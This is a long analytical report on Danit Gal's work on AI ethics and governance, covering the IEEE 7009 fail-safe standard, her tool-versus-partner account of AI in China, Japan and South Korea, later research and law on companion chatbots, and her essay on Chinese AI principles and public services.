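# Danit Gal on AI Ethics and Governance in China, Japan and South Korea

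## Gal's career and the fail-safe standard for autonomous systems, from 2017

Danit Gal is a technology policy researcher who works on the ethics, safety and governance of artificial intelligence (AI). In her main writings, from 2019 to 2021, she examines how people and institutions in China, Japan and South Korea think about AI and robots, and how far their views differ from those common in the West. Before and during that work, she helped run a more technical project under the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) to develop a standard for how autonomous machines can fail safely.

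Gal had worked in two of the three countries, China and Japan. In November 2017 she was a Yenching Scholar at Peking University and an international strategic adviser to Tsinghua University's iCenter, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *New Standards Projects At IEEE On Ethics Of Autonomous And Intelligent Systems* (2017). She then moved to Tokyo as a project assistant professor at Keio University's Cyber Civilization Research Center, a post listed in an undated World Governments Summit biography. Ema, Gal and colleagues write in *AI Principles to Practice* that after Keio she advised the United Nations on technology until the end of December 2020. By early 2021 she was writing from Cambridge. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre there, already had her as an associate fellow during her Keio years, according to its page *Danit Gal*.

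Her most recent affiliations are harder to date. The Carnegie Council's undated page *Danit Gal* lists the Cambridge fellowship together with a visiting research fellowship at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore. It describes her UN job as past, so the text was written after 2020. It also uses the IEEE standard's draft number, so the text probably predates the final version, which came out in July 2024. The page is therefore decent evidence of her affiliations in the early 2020s but weak evidence of them in 2026.

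Gal has held several unpaid or part-time roles on both sides of the divide she writes about. In early 2021 she sat on the executive committees of the Global Initiative, a programme on the ethics of autonomous machines run by the US-based engineering society IEEE, and the AI4SDGs Cooperation Network at the Beijing Academy of AI (SDGs are the UN's Sustainable Development Goals). According to the Carnegie Council, she was also a founding editor of Springer's journal *AI and Ethics*.

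### From principles to standards

Between 2016 and 2019, governments, companies and professional societies published many lists of AI ethics principles. The principles name values that AI should respect, such as fairness, privacy and safety, and most have no legal force. IEEE started its Global Initiative in 2016 and published the first full edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* in March 2019. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence released guidelines in 2017, and Japan's Cabinet Office released its *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* in 2019.

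Some of the people impatient with these lists had helped to write them. Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo served on the bodies behind both Japanese documents. In the introduction to the 2021 collection by Ema and colleagues, Ema wrote that principles were now numerous, but that people outside the AI community struggled to understand them or the work under way to implement them. Ema added that the same people sometimes turned up at one international meeting after another. IEEE seems to have recognized the gap too, since the opening chapter of its 2019 edition is titled "From Principles to Practice".

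Everybody agrees that a drone should be safe, but the engineer who builds one also needs to know how fast it must notice a lost signal, what it should do next, and which test would show that it will. A technical standard can specify these things, and IEEE started a series of them, P7000, alongside its principles. (The P marks a project still in draft.) A table in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes P7000 as covering a process for handling ethical concerns during design, P7001 as covering testable levels of transparency, and P7008 as covering "nudges", the hints by which a machine steers its user's behaviour. Gal's project was P7009, on fail-safe design.

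### What it means to fail safely

Fail-safe design means building a system so that it ends in a state that does little or no harm when something goes wrong. For example, a fail-safe railway signal turns red when it loses power. The fail-safe mechanism must detect the fault, select a harmless state and bring the system into it.

Engineers distinguish "fail-safe" from two related terms, "fail-operational" and "fail-degraded". *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines all three for cars. Roughly, a fail-operational system keeps doing its whole job despite the fault, because a backup takes over. A fail-degraded system does a reduced job, like a car that can still drive to the garage at low speed. A fail-safe system may stop doing its job entirely, provided nobody gets hurt.

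IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), the form that opened the P7009 project, warns that systems that keep operating after "an intended or unintended malfunction" can harm users, society and the environment. ("Intended" presumably covers sabotage.) Developers, installers and operators therefore needed clear technical criteria for ending a compromised operation safely and consistently.

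For many autonomous machines, though, stopping is dangerous. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that inspects underground mines, where it has no GPS and may lose its signal. If it cut its motors, it would fall. To fail safely, it retraces its path and lands, so the parts it needs for the return flight must survive whatever fault triggered the return. The project's engineers therefore ran a dependent failure analysis, which looks for a single cause that could disable two supposedly separate parts. They tested the drone in the laboratory and in a simulator, but getting stronger evidence that the scheme works in harsh underground conditions is still an open problem.

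According to the 2017 form, the standard would describe such mechanisms and set out how to measure and test whether a system fails safely. It would also explain how to certify the result on a scale from weak to strong, and how to improve a system that did badly.

In an example invented for this report, a delivery robot on a city pavement loses its cameras and laser scanner at the same moment. This gives an idea of what such a scale would have to capture.

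- **Weak:** nothing checks the sensors independently, so the robot drives on by its last map until a remote operator notices.
- **Middling:** a separate timer cuts the motors and applies the brakes if no fresh reading arrives within half a second. This is harmless on the pavement and dangerous on a road crossing. If the robot spends 5% of its driving time on crossings, and failures strike at random moments, one failure in twenty leaves it standing in traffic.
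- **Strong:** on a crossing, the robot counts its wheel turns to creep the last few metres to the kerb, sounding a warning. It stops there, calls the operator and stays put until somebody has inspected it. Its brakes are spring-loaded and close when the power goes, because a dead battery would take out sensors, timer and motors together.

A tester could deliberately blind the robot a few hundred times along its route and count how often it stops somewhere harmless. But creeping forward blind puts pedestrians at some risk, so even the strong design trades one harm against another. The count also depends on the route, since the same robot would do well on a fenced campus and badly in a city centre. A grade of "strong" therefore means little without a statement of where the robot operates. Farrell and colleagues write in their 2026 report that many deployed autonomous systems are reliable only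 within a limited set of conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain.

That may partly explain why the scale no longer appears. The IEEE (2024) summary of the finished standard keeps most of the 2017 scope but omits the sentence about measuring from weak to strong, and the scope clause in the IEEE (2024) library record omits it too. Kenneth Wallace, in *A Brief Introduction To The Evidence Base*, describes the standard as a "requirement-based framework", which suggests a set of things that a design must do or have. The working group probably replaced grading with requirements, though a shortened scope statement does not prove this.

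### What can go wrong, and for whom

In October 2021, Gal and seven co-authors described the unfinished standard in a six-page conference paper, *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2022), which appeared online on 14 February 2022. They noted that autonomous systems are complex and diverse and will probably work in surroundings that change unpredictably. They attributed failures to natural stresses from the environment, wear in the components, and inadequacies in the system's model of its environment.

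Engineers have long dealt with stress and wear, but a bad model of the world is more particular to autonomous systems, which can fail even when nothing in them has broken. The 2026 workshop report gives the example of a vehicle's vision system that detects a person in a picture on the side of a moving bus and infers that a pedestrian is crossing the road. The camera and computer may both be working properly, and a self-test would pass. Checking for broken parts would not catch this failure, so a fail-safe mechanism also has to monitor the machine's behavior. The published standard appears to reflect this. IEEE's library record indexes it under "anomalous behavior", "consideration of context" and "residual risk", although index terms are weak evidence of a text's argument.

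The 2021 paper also works through two use cases, one from a heavily regulated sector and one from a lightly regulated sector, since the standard has to serve both. In nuclear inspection, an example from the 2026 report, a robot's safety system must be physically separate from its control system, with enough redundancy that one fault cannot disable both. A nuclear developer would meet that requirement even without an IEEE standard. A voluntary standard could add the most for products like cheap household robots, where there may be no such requirement from a regulator, but their makers would also be under little pressure to follow it.

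### How the working group gathered its evidence

The group kept an evidence base, *7009X EB*, which lists published sources relevant to fail-safe design. It grew out of a larger collection first used to inform decisions in industry, and its entries are sorted by a scheme adapted from evidence-based medicine. Of the 505 entries in version 2.1, Wallace counts 365 as systematic syntheses of earlier research, 70 as single empirical studies, 44 as standards, 20 as summaries and 6 as operational sources. The standards listed include the IEC 61508 series on the functional safety of electronic systems.

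The search used about forty word stems, including "fail.safe", "anomal.", "tolerabl.", "ethi." and "regulat.", and a source had to match only one of them. Stems this broad match many sources, so reviewers then judged whether to include each one.

The 505 sources in version 2.1 include a second list, compiled for the standard's planned extension, and sources that the group had known earlier but had not entered. The last version before the ballot on the standard held 322. The list took formal shape only in December 2022, five and a half years into the project, to help members review existing drafts. It records the literature the group had to hand, with a year, title, link and version details for each source, but it does not tie sources to clauses of the standard, so it cannot show why the standard requires what it does. Wallace cautions that a source's presence on the list does not imply that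 it influenced the text.

### From P7009 to IEEE 7009-2024

IEEE approved the project on 15 June 2017, with Gal as chair, no vice chair and about thirty expected participants. The first ballot was planned for December 2018 and submission for final review for October 2019, but the ballot ran from November 2023 to March 2024. IEEE's board approved the standard on 20 May 2024, and IEEE published it on 5 July as IEEE 7009-2024, with Wallace as chair of the working group. Anyone can read it for free.

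Gal had moved from chair to vice chair well before then. Biographies from her Keio years list her as chair, while the OECD's page *Danit Gal*, from her time at the UN, lists her as vice chair, so the change came by the end of 2020. None of them gives a reason for it.

The records support only modest claims about her role. She chaired the group when it began and for some time after, later served as vice chair, and was the sixth of eight authors on the 2021 paper. The project form lists her as chair but does not show who drafted the scope, so the weak-to-strong scale may have been someone else's idea. Marie Farrell, the paper's first author, was the group's secretary, and Wallace compiled the evidence base. Credit for the technical content belongs to the working group as a whole.

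The group has since moved from design to operation. On 12 November 2024 IEEE approved a follow-on project, P7009.1. IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* covers interventions when a system behaves anomalously. The capabilities it defines would form part of an operator's safety management system. For instance, if several delivery robots froze at the same crossing in one week, the operator would need a way to spot the pattern and pull the fleet off that route. Wallace's search terms for the extension suggest a similar focus and include "near.miss", "root.cause.analy." and "learn.from.incident".

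P7009.1 was still forthcoming in June 2026, when Farrell and colleagues published their workshop report. Farrell, Luckcuck and Michael Fisher, who also took part, had co-written the 2021 paper with Gal, so they know the standard well, and their claims for it are modest. They list IEEE 7009 among several standards that offer "initial guidance", but judge existing standards poorly suited to systems that adapt, learn and work in open surroundings, as many of the machines P7009 set out to cover do. Their roadmap puts systems that monitor and verify themselves, and broad acceptance by regulators, more than twenty years away.

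## Tools or partners: the Oxford Handbook chapter, 2019 to 2020

Gal's main academic work is chapter 32 of the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (2020). She posted a draft in June 2019. The chapter is about machines that many people would rather not treat as equipment, whereas the fail-safe standard treats a machine as equipment that has to stop harmlessly.

Gal (2019), in *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, places China, Japan and South Korea on a tool-partner spectrum, which runs from regarding AI and robots as instruments under human command to regarding them as companions, or even as members of society. For each country, she compares policy and ethical principles with academic thought and local practice, and with popular culture. Heath (2020), in *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, a summary of the chapter for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reports that Gal places South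 Korea in the "tool range", China mostly in the same range, and Japan in the "partner range". Gal thinks all three are still moving along the spectrum.

These are judgements rather than scores. Heath mentions no rule for weighing a government guideline against a television drama. That weighting matters a lot because Gal finds policy closer to the tool end than culture is in all three countries.

### South Korea

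The South Korean case rests mostly on official documents. In April 2018 the National Information Society Agency published ethics guidelines that built on an earlier charter for robots. In Heath's summary, the guidelines make users responsible for regulating their own use, providers for assessing harm to society, and developers for removing bias. They also call for AI without "antisocial" characteristics, a term Gal later uses more broadly.

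The Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) issued its own code the same year, after protests over its involvement in developing lethal autonomous weapons. Under the code's third principle, AI should follow explicit and implicit human intentions. If several people are involved, it should follow the person with the highest priority or the closest relationship.

Gal sees a clash between this rule and the developers' duty to remove bias. Suppose a hiring assistant learns from a manager's past choices that the manager prefers young men, while a junior recruiter tells it to rank candidates on merit. Under the KAIST rule, the assistant would follow the manager's preference, even though it is only implicit, because the manager ranks higher. Under the national guidelines, the developer would have to remove that preference. A rule about whose orders count also needs a limit on what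 that person may order, though KAIST could rightly reply that a machine with two conflicting orders has to obey somebody.

Korean television dramas cast robots as relatives, friends and lovers. According to Heath, South Koreans still seem more comfortable with functional robots, because they have more control over them. But in a comparison cited in a Nautilus essay, 92% of Koreans thought robots should have social roles, while 53% of Americans saw them as tools. The South Korean government also distributes Hyodol, a soft doll with big eyes that keeps old people company, reminds them to take their medicine and sends an alert if it detects no movement.

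This seems to conflict with South Korea's place in the tool range, but the scale may be at fault. The Koreans in that comparison also liked robots as assistants more than the Turkish and American participants did, and an assistant takes orders. The spectrum seems to combine two separate questions, who is in command and whether there is a relationship. A dog owner, for example, can give a dog orders and still have a relationship with it.

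### China

Gal finds that Chinese officials and companies take a position close to South Korea's. The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence was drafting ethical guidelines under Chen Xiaoping, and according to Heath, the group had already noticed that it is difficult to build an intelligent tool with the traits of a desirable partner.

Academic work went much further. The Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, led by Zeng Yi, apply harmony (和), an idea also found in official Chinese principles, to people and machines through mutual respect, empathy and altruism. They include proposals that AI should have privacy and that humans should not be biased against machines. Hanniman Huang suggested treating AI and robots as a new species that could eventually belong to human society. Gal connects such ideas with the Chinese Buddhist teaching that everything can be cultivated towards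 enlightenment. Her example from popular culture is Xian'er, a robot monk who engages with Buddhist scripture and has over a million followers on social media.

Her most important Chinese example is probably XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl. Heath reports that it has over 660 million users and quotes Gal as writing that they often see it as a friend or love interest. The figure counts registrations, so it includes people who tried the chatbot only once. Still, it shows that companion AI was already a mass product in China when Gal was writing.

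### Japan

Japan falls in the partner range more because of its society than because of its government. Official policy supports both the tool and the partner view. Society 5.0, the vision in the government's 2016 science and technology plan, describes people living and evolving alongside AI and robots that anticipate their needs. This could create what Heath calls a "push rather than pull culture", in which services arrive before anybody asks for them. In its 2019 principles, the Cabinet Office also calls for a society built on AI, but warns against overdependence and the loss of human dignity. In the 2021 collection by Ema and colleagues, Gal cites Takehiro Ohya of Keio University, who explains the human-centric wording partly as a move towards Western views.

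The cultural evidence is richer. *Astro Boy* and *Doraemon* introduced generations of Japanese children to friendly robots, and some of those children became engineers. SoftBank marketed its humanoid robot Pepper as a friend, a sibling and a possible love interest, among other things. Owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, have given broken ones Buddhist funerals. Gal's 2021 essay adds Kiyomori, a humanoid robot whose makers took it to a Shinto shrine to pray for its own safety and the success of the industry. The essay also describes how a Tokyo ward gave local residency to Shibuya Mirai, a chatbot with the persona of a seven-year-old boy.

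Gal's oddest example is article 9 of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's 2017 guidelines. Most AI ethics principles address people, but this article requires AI itself to follow the guidelines, in the same manner as the organization's members, if it is to become "a member or a quasi-member of society". Gal reads this as normalizing the social integration of AI, but it could equally be read as setting a rather strict condition for that integration.

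Some of this evidence is weak. Pepper's family roles come from SoftBank's marketing, and residency for a chatbot is symbolic. Gal also reports that over 3,700 people had sought marriage certificates with a holographic version of the virtual singer Hatsune Miku. Gatebox, which makes the hologram, issued these certificates itself, and they have no legal force. Even at face value, 3,700 people are about three in every 100,000 Japanese.

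### Gatebox and the three ethical problems

Gatebox is also the product that raises all three of Gal's ethical concerns. Before Miku, its hologram was Azuma Hikari, a young female character the makers presented as both a home assistant and a virtual wife.

The Anthropomorphized Tools Paradox arises when a designer gives a tool human features and people start to treat it as a partner. Designers usually do this to make a machine easier and more pleasant to use, but a voice and a face also encourage users to confide in it, trust it and miss it when it is gone, which makes little sense with an appliance. This is a side effect of most such products, but it was Gatebox's selling point, and Heath quotes Gal calling Gatebox a "rare edge case" of intentional anthropomorphizing. That description was fair in 2019 but is now out of date, because companion apps are common enough for China to have written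 a law about them.

Female objectification follows from the particular human features the makers chose. The buyer of a Gatebox gets a virtual wife who is always at home, does as she is told and belongs to him. XiaoIce and Rinna, a Japanese chatbot with the persona of a schoolgirl, fit the same pattern. Gal's worry is understandable, but her examples cannot show whether such products change how men treat women. The market has also broadened since she wrote. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026) studies Chinese women who use an AI boyfriend on the app Soul.

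Gal takes "antisocial" from the South Korean guidelines and extends it to technology that damages human relationships or social values. She considers both the paradox and objectification clearly antisocial. That judgment seems too quick, at least for the paradox. Heath links Gatebox's popularity to loneliness in Japan. The hologram is antisocial in Gal's sense if it keeps a lonely man from looking for company, but the charge is much weaker if it fills evenings he would have spent alone anyway.

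Hyodol is a harder case for her. The doll is an anthropomorphized tool, but a 2023 study by Heesun Shin and Chihyung Jeon, quoted in Nautilus, found that it shifts and redistributes the work of human carers without replacing them. An old woman who takes her pills because a doll reminded her has not obviously lost a relationship. It matters what the machine displaces, and people can't tell that from its face or voice.

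### Does animism explain Japan?

Gal attributes part of Japan's openness to techno-animism, the idea that technological objects can have a spirit or a sacred nature. In Shinto, spirits may dwell in objects, and in Japanese Buddhism everything has the nature of the Buddha, so a robot need not be seen as foreign to the natural world.

The anthropologist Fabio Gygi criticises this kind of explanation in *Robot Companions*. He is responding to earlier scholars, not Gal, but his objections apply to her as well. Historians know very little about early Shinto, and he traces the picture of an ancient, egalitarian nature religion largely to Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s. The favourite examples also have more ordinary explanations. The curator of a robot priest at a Yokohama cemetery told a journalist that it never forgot an anniversary and worked for free. In the early 1980s many factories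 held consecration ceremonies for new robots, then dropped them as robots became common. If workers had believed that robots were sacred, the ceremonies should have increased with the number of robots. Gygi concludes that techno-animism is "a belief about belief", meaning that it describes what outsiders think the Japanese think.

He accepts that objects can seem alive and attributes this to rituals, design and chance encounters, which he calls a technology of animation. One example is from Kubo Akinori's fieldwork among Aibo owners. At a meeting in a community centre, an Aibo stopped in front of a paper screen, looked around and thrust its head through it. An engineer would have diagnosed a faulty sensor, but the owner saw a mischievous personality. Other Aibos seemed to dislike certain people because those people's voices were at the wrong pitch to trigger the handshake command. In both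 cases, the dog's failure as a tool made it more of a partner. The owners found their dogs enigmatic, but they did not attribute life (*inochi*) to them.

Gygi argues that the image of a robot-loving Japan serves the government's branding and its resistance to immigration, since a country that welcomes care robots can do without Filipino nurses. Shibuya Mirai's residency looks less charming in light of this argument. Gal comes close to Gygi's point in 2021, when she notes that automation would reduce the need for foreign labour.

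Gal's spectrum from tool to partner is harder to defend than the rest of her account. The funerals happened, whatever the mourners believed, and in 2021 she wrote that no single factor, including religion, could explain Japan's acceptance of AI. But Tamura's *From Interiority to Interaction*, building on Gygi, argues that people negotiate whether a machine is a tool or a partner as they deal with it. The same Aibo can be a pet in the living room and a machine on the repair bench. If that is right, a country's place on the spectrum is at best an average over many such encounters.

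### What psychologists have measured

Cross-cultural psychologists have tried to test whether East Asians and Westerners react differently to robots. Yam, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots*, set out possible explanations for such a difference. One is history and religion. Buddhism and Shinto place humans among other beings, while Christianity and much Western philosophy set them apart, so Westerners may see a clever machine as a rival. Another is exposure, since people may get used to machines, and China, Japan and South Korea are among the largest markets for industrial robots.

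The evidence they review is mixed, with some studies finding warmer attitudes in the East and others the reverse. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, which compares Dutch and Japanese participants, notes that earlier studies mostly found negative Japanese attitudes on only one part of a standard questionnaire, and that the part differed each time. A deep religious difference ought to produce more consistent results.

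The results for social chatbots are clearer. PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* reports on work by Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine, published in 2025. They first studied 675 students at a Canadian university, 419 of East Asian descent and 256 of European descent. Both groups expected to enjoy talking to a friend more than to a chatbot, but the gap was 2.85 standard deviations among students of European descent and 1.60 among those of East Asian descent. The students then read a friendly text exchange labelled as a conversation with either a chatbot or another person. Both groups approved less of the chatbot version, and the gap was again wider among students of European descent.

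The second study preregistered its hypotheses and recruited 314 adults in China, 310 in Japan and 360 in the United States. The Chinese participants expected to enjoy a chatbot more than a stranger, while the Americans ranked the chatbot last. For the text exchange, Americans approved of bonding with a chatbot 0.60 standard deviations less than bonding with a person. The Chinese gap was 0.18, which was not reliably different from zero, and the Japanese gap did not differ reliably from the American one.

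This order differs from what one would expect from Gal's spectrum, where Japan is the outlier. It fits her description of Chinese popular culture better than her overall placement of China. But Folk's team measured attitudes to chatbots, and the Japanese might still stand out in their attitudes to robots. The study also had no South Korean sample.

The results only partly support animism as the cause. The two groups of Canadian students differed in their attitudes to chatbots but not in their animistic beliefs. In the second study, Chinese and Japanese participants scored higher than Americans on animism and on the tendency to attribute human traits to technology. That tendency statistically accounted for part of the difference in expected enjoyment, even after the researchers controlled for animism and exposure. But they measured everything at one time, so liking chatbots could also lead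 people to humanize them. And the participants only imagined a conversation with a chatbot or read someone else's.

Differences between individuals may matter as much as those between nations. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants used a companion chatbot over three weeks while a control group played word games. People's desire to connect with others predicted how human the chatbot later seemed to them (a correlation of 0.40), but their loneliness on the first day did not (0.03). This makes it harder to explain virtual wives as a product of lonely societies.

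### Human-like AI in Chinese and South Korean law

Gal wrote in 2019 that Chinese policy was heading towards tool-oriented guidelines, but there was already evidence against this. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) point out in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the government's 2017 AI plan had called for assistants capable of emotional interaction, and that in 2025 the State Council wanted faster development of companion apps.

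The best test is a set of rules that five Chinese agencies issued on 10 April 2026 and that took effect on 15 July. According to City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the rules cover services offered to the public that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots, work assistants and teaching tools are exempt unless they also provide such interaction.

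Parts of the text do present the AI as a machine. Article 18 requires providers to tell users that they are dealing with AI, to repeat this prominently to anyone who shows signs of dependence, and to remind every user of the time after every two hours of continuous use. Article 19 forbids a service from continuing the conversation when the user wants to leave. Article 14 bans virtual relatives and partners for minors.

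Yet the rules also promote companionship. Article 6 encourages providers to expand into care for children and company for the elderly, and CGTN (2026) reports that the regulator acknowledged the benefits of AI in education and elderly care. The December draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), covered emotional interaction whether or not it was continuing. According to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, the draft also barred services from simulating the relatives of elderly users. The final text allows adults to have AI spouses and drops the ban on simulating elderly users' relatives, calling instead for providers to guide older users and warn them of risks.

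The rules mainly protect people's relationships with one another. Article 8 prohibits flattering users into emotional dependence in ways that damage their real relationships, and article 10 bars providers from making the replacement of social interaction a goal of the service. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan told Chinese media that dependence on such services can erode social skills, Sixth Tone reports. Gal's concept of "antisocial development", which came from a South Korean document, is very close to all this and has held up better than her placement of China.

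Viewing AI as a tool can even favour companions. Xin Yanyan (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California. Xin argues that the American laws presume AI to be a neutral tool, leave the relationship to the user's choice and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese rules start from the user's vulnerability. This contrast is a little generous to China, because its rules identify vulnerable users mostly by age. Dong and Wang want the rules to consider mental state too. The chatbot trial suggests how difficult that would be, since the wish for connection mattered in it and loneliness did not.

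South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, fits the tool range more neatly. Article 31 requires companies to tell users in advance when a product runs on generative or "high-impact" AI, and article 34 requires human supervision of high-impact systems. But the Act's list of high-impact fields, which includes nuclear safety, hiring and loans, does not include companionship, and the Act has no counterpart to China's ban on cultivating emotional dependence. Gal wrote that South Korean policy "makes a stand against partner AI and robots". That was perhaps true of the 2018 guidelines, but the Act mainly requires the maker of an AI girlfriend to tell customers that the product is AI.

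## China's AI principles: the 2020 essay for Nesta

In May 2020 Gal published *China's Approach to AI Ethics*, an essay about AI in Chinese hospitals, schools, cities and courts. The Handbook chapter, by contrast, discusses robot companions. The essay appeared in *The AI Powered State*, a collection on Chinese public services from the British innovation foundation Nesta. Gal was advising the UN at the time.

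Gal argues that China does debate AI ethics, contrary to what she calls a Western misconception. She writes that Chinese principles largely match global ones, that the discussions have unprecedented government support, and that people in China are already exploring how the principles interact with the country's cultural heritage.

Gal does not name anybody who holds the misconception, but Hessy Elliott makes the same complaint about Western media in the collection's introduction. Gal is plainly right on the narrow point, since by mid-2019 China had at least three sets of principles, each backed by a ministry. It is harder to establish whether the debate restrains the people who build and use AI, especially the state.

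### Three documents from 2019

| Document | Backer | Drafter | What Gal finds distinctive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing AI Principles (May) | Ministry of Science and Technology | Beijing Academy of AI | "Optimising symbiosis", practical goals, long-term planning |
| Joint Pledge on AI Industry Self-Discipline (draft, May) | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Article 10, on ethical reviews and industry supervision |
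| Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI (June) | Ministry of Science and Technology | National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee | "Human-machine harmony" |

Zeng Yi, who helped draft the Beijing principles and also led the Harmonious AI Principles, told Gal that "optimising symbiosis" refers to harmony (和), the idea that all forms of life evolve together rather than in competition. The Governance Principles express this more directly, putting harmony and friendliness first in their list of eight, ahead of fairness, inclusivity, privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration and agile governance. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 report from MERICS, a Berlin think tank on China, calls the Governance Principles the most official formulation of China's approach up to then.

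Gal uses "unique" rather freely about these texts. She applies it to the hands-on approach of the Beijing principles, but IEEE's guidelines from two months earlier were also an attempt to put principles into practice. She also calls harmony, as applied to ethics, unique to China, but the article she cites for this compares ancient Chinese and Greek ideals of harmony, and Japan's Society 5.0 also has people evolving alongside AI. China probably does stand out, more narrowly, for making harmony between people and machines an official principle.

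Article 10 of the Joint Pledge has turned out to matter more. Under it, companies should build ethical principles into all their AI work, carry out ethical reviews and gradually strengthen supervision of the industry. Gal thought this would mean much stronger enforcement than is usual in AI ethics, if the pledge materialised.

### Four public services

Gal next looks at how AI ethics works out in practice, and asks which problems are peculiar to China.

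In healthcare, AI needs large amounts of patient data, and Gal reports frequent leaks affecting tens of millions of people. She considers this a problem that other countries share, but one that the size of China's health system makes more serious. She thinks China's response is distinctive because it does more than Western countries to pass privacy laws and punish violators. According to the MERICS report, however, healthcare accounted for 60% of the data breaches reported in China in 2017 and 2018. Strict monitoring also reveals more leaks, so the figure does not show that enforcement is weak.

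Her other medical example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments. It was trained on Western data, and some of its recommendations did not apply to Chinese patients. Gal regards bias as a global problem that is fairly new to Chinese discussion. She writes that China, with its largely homogeneous population, has worked mainly on dialect differences and the urban-rural divide, which is an odd claim given that the essay mentions Xinjiang on the next page.

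In education, some systems record and analyse pupils' facial expressions to see how they respond to a lesson. The pupils are minors, and China was amending its law on their protection to cover cyberspace. Gal thinks both the problem and the government's approach are similar to those elsewhere. She also worries about access, since rural schools have less of the technology and too few teachers to provide what it doesn't. Other countries have similar divides, but she thinks China stands out for the scale of its state-backed effort, and she expects its solutions to spread to other developing countries. Later evidence supports her concern about rural schools. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Education Experiment*, the education ministry wants basic AI access in all primary and secondary schools by 2030, but the gap between official optimism and rural reality is "enormous".

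Gal is most critical of smart cities, where residents have their faces scanned to board the subway, sort their rubbish and get toilet paper in public lavatories. She notes that China had been criticized for using facial recognition in Xinjiang to monitor people based on racial profiling. Her sharpest criticism is that privacy law protects citizens' data from companies and other private actors but does not limit the government's access to it. In this respect, she writes, China lags behind other countries. She still classes the basic problem as shared, because many other countries use facial recognition for racial profiling, and says that China differs in magnitude and scope.

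She reaches a similar conclusion about social credit, the attempt to rate the trustworthiness of people and firms. American companies already use similar methods, so she considers only the government's role and the scale unique. Both countries' systems lack transparency, and citizens who do not know how a score is calculated will struggle to appeal against it. Gal wants this fixed before scores become mandatory. She describes them as still largely voluntary, which may be fair for the scores that some cities were trying out. But Dev Lewis's essay in the same collection also describes national blacklists, which are not voluntary and were designed to make up for the courts' failure to enforce the law.

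Gal sees scale as the main distinctive feature in most of these cases, and she treats it as a difference of degree. But with surveillance, scale can change the problem itself. One camera at a subway gate shows that a woman took a train on Tuesday, while linked cameras at every gate, park and recycling point can reconstruct her movements for the whole week.

### Which city has the smart court?

In the PDF of the collection, Gal refers to the smart courts that Eugeniu Han describes in Shanghai. The same sentence in Nesta's web version has Hangzhou instead of Shanghai.

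The PDF is right about Han. His essay covers System 206, which Shanghai's High People's Court uses in criminal cases. The system compares pieces of evidence and alerts the judge to contradictions. It also finds similar past cases and recommends a sentence.

But Gal's argument does not fit Shanghai. She objects that Alibaba is the defendant in most of the cases and also helped to create the smart court. An e-commerce company would not usually be the defendant in a criminal court, and Han names the speech-recognition company iFlytek as the partner in System 206. He mentions Alibaba only in connection with City Brain, Hangzhou's traffic management system. Gal was probably thinking of a court in Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city, that hears disputes about online shopping. But she cites no source for Alibaba's role, so she hasn't shown that a company helped to build the court that judges it, which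 is the only part of this case she calls unique to China. The question she considers shared with other countries, who answers for an opaque system's decisions, doesn't depend on Alibaba.

Han's own worries about Shanghai are better grounded. A recommended sentence may serve as evidence against defendants who have no chance to test the data or the algorithm. The system also flags judges whose sentences differ from the norm, which could expose biased judges but could also single out those who are lenient in political cases. The state has a conflict of interest because it prosecutes the cases and also commissioned the software.

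### Do the same words mean the same values?

Gal's critics mostly accept that the Chinese principles read like Western ones. Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese law and governance at Leiden University whose essay follows hers in the collection, accepts this but disagrees with Gal about how to explain the principles.

Creemers starts from Communist Party ideology, which in his account holds that society obeys objective laws (*guilü*) that a government can discover and use much as an engineer uses physics. On this view, a social problem has one correct answer, so conflict means that somebody has made a mistake, and individual rights hold only as long as they do not obstruct the Party's programme. AI appeals to the leadership because it could provide the data and computing power to run a country this way. The government's 2017 AI plan calls for better medical care and education, and in the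 same paragraph for AI that can "grasp group cognition and psychological changes" to keep society stable.

Gal treats surveillance as a gap in privacy protection, whereas Creemers sees it as one of the policy's aims. Gal does not answer this challenge in her essay, because she never asks what the government wants from AI beyond better services.

*The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2020) also begins with the 2017 plan, including its aims of world leadership by 2030 and a trillion-yuan industry. In a summary of the article, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute picks out courts, social credit and Xinjiang, all of which Gal had covered a month earlier. The Institute puts more emphasis on Xinjiang, calling the surveillance programme there possibly the most egregious example of its kind, while Gal gives it one sentence before moving on to other countries.

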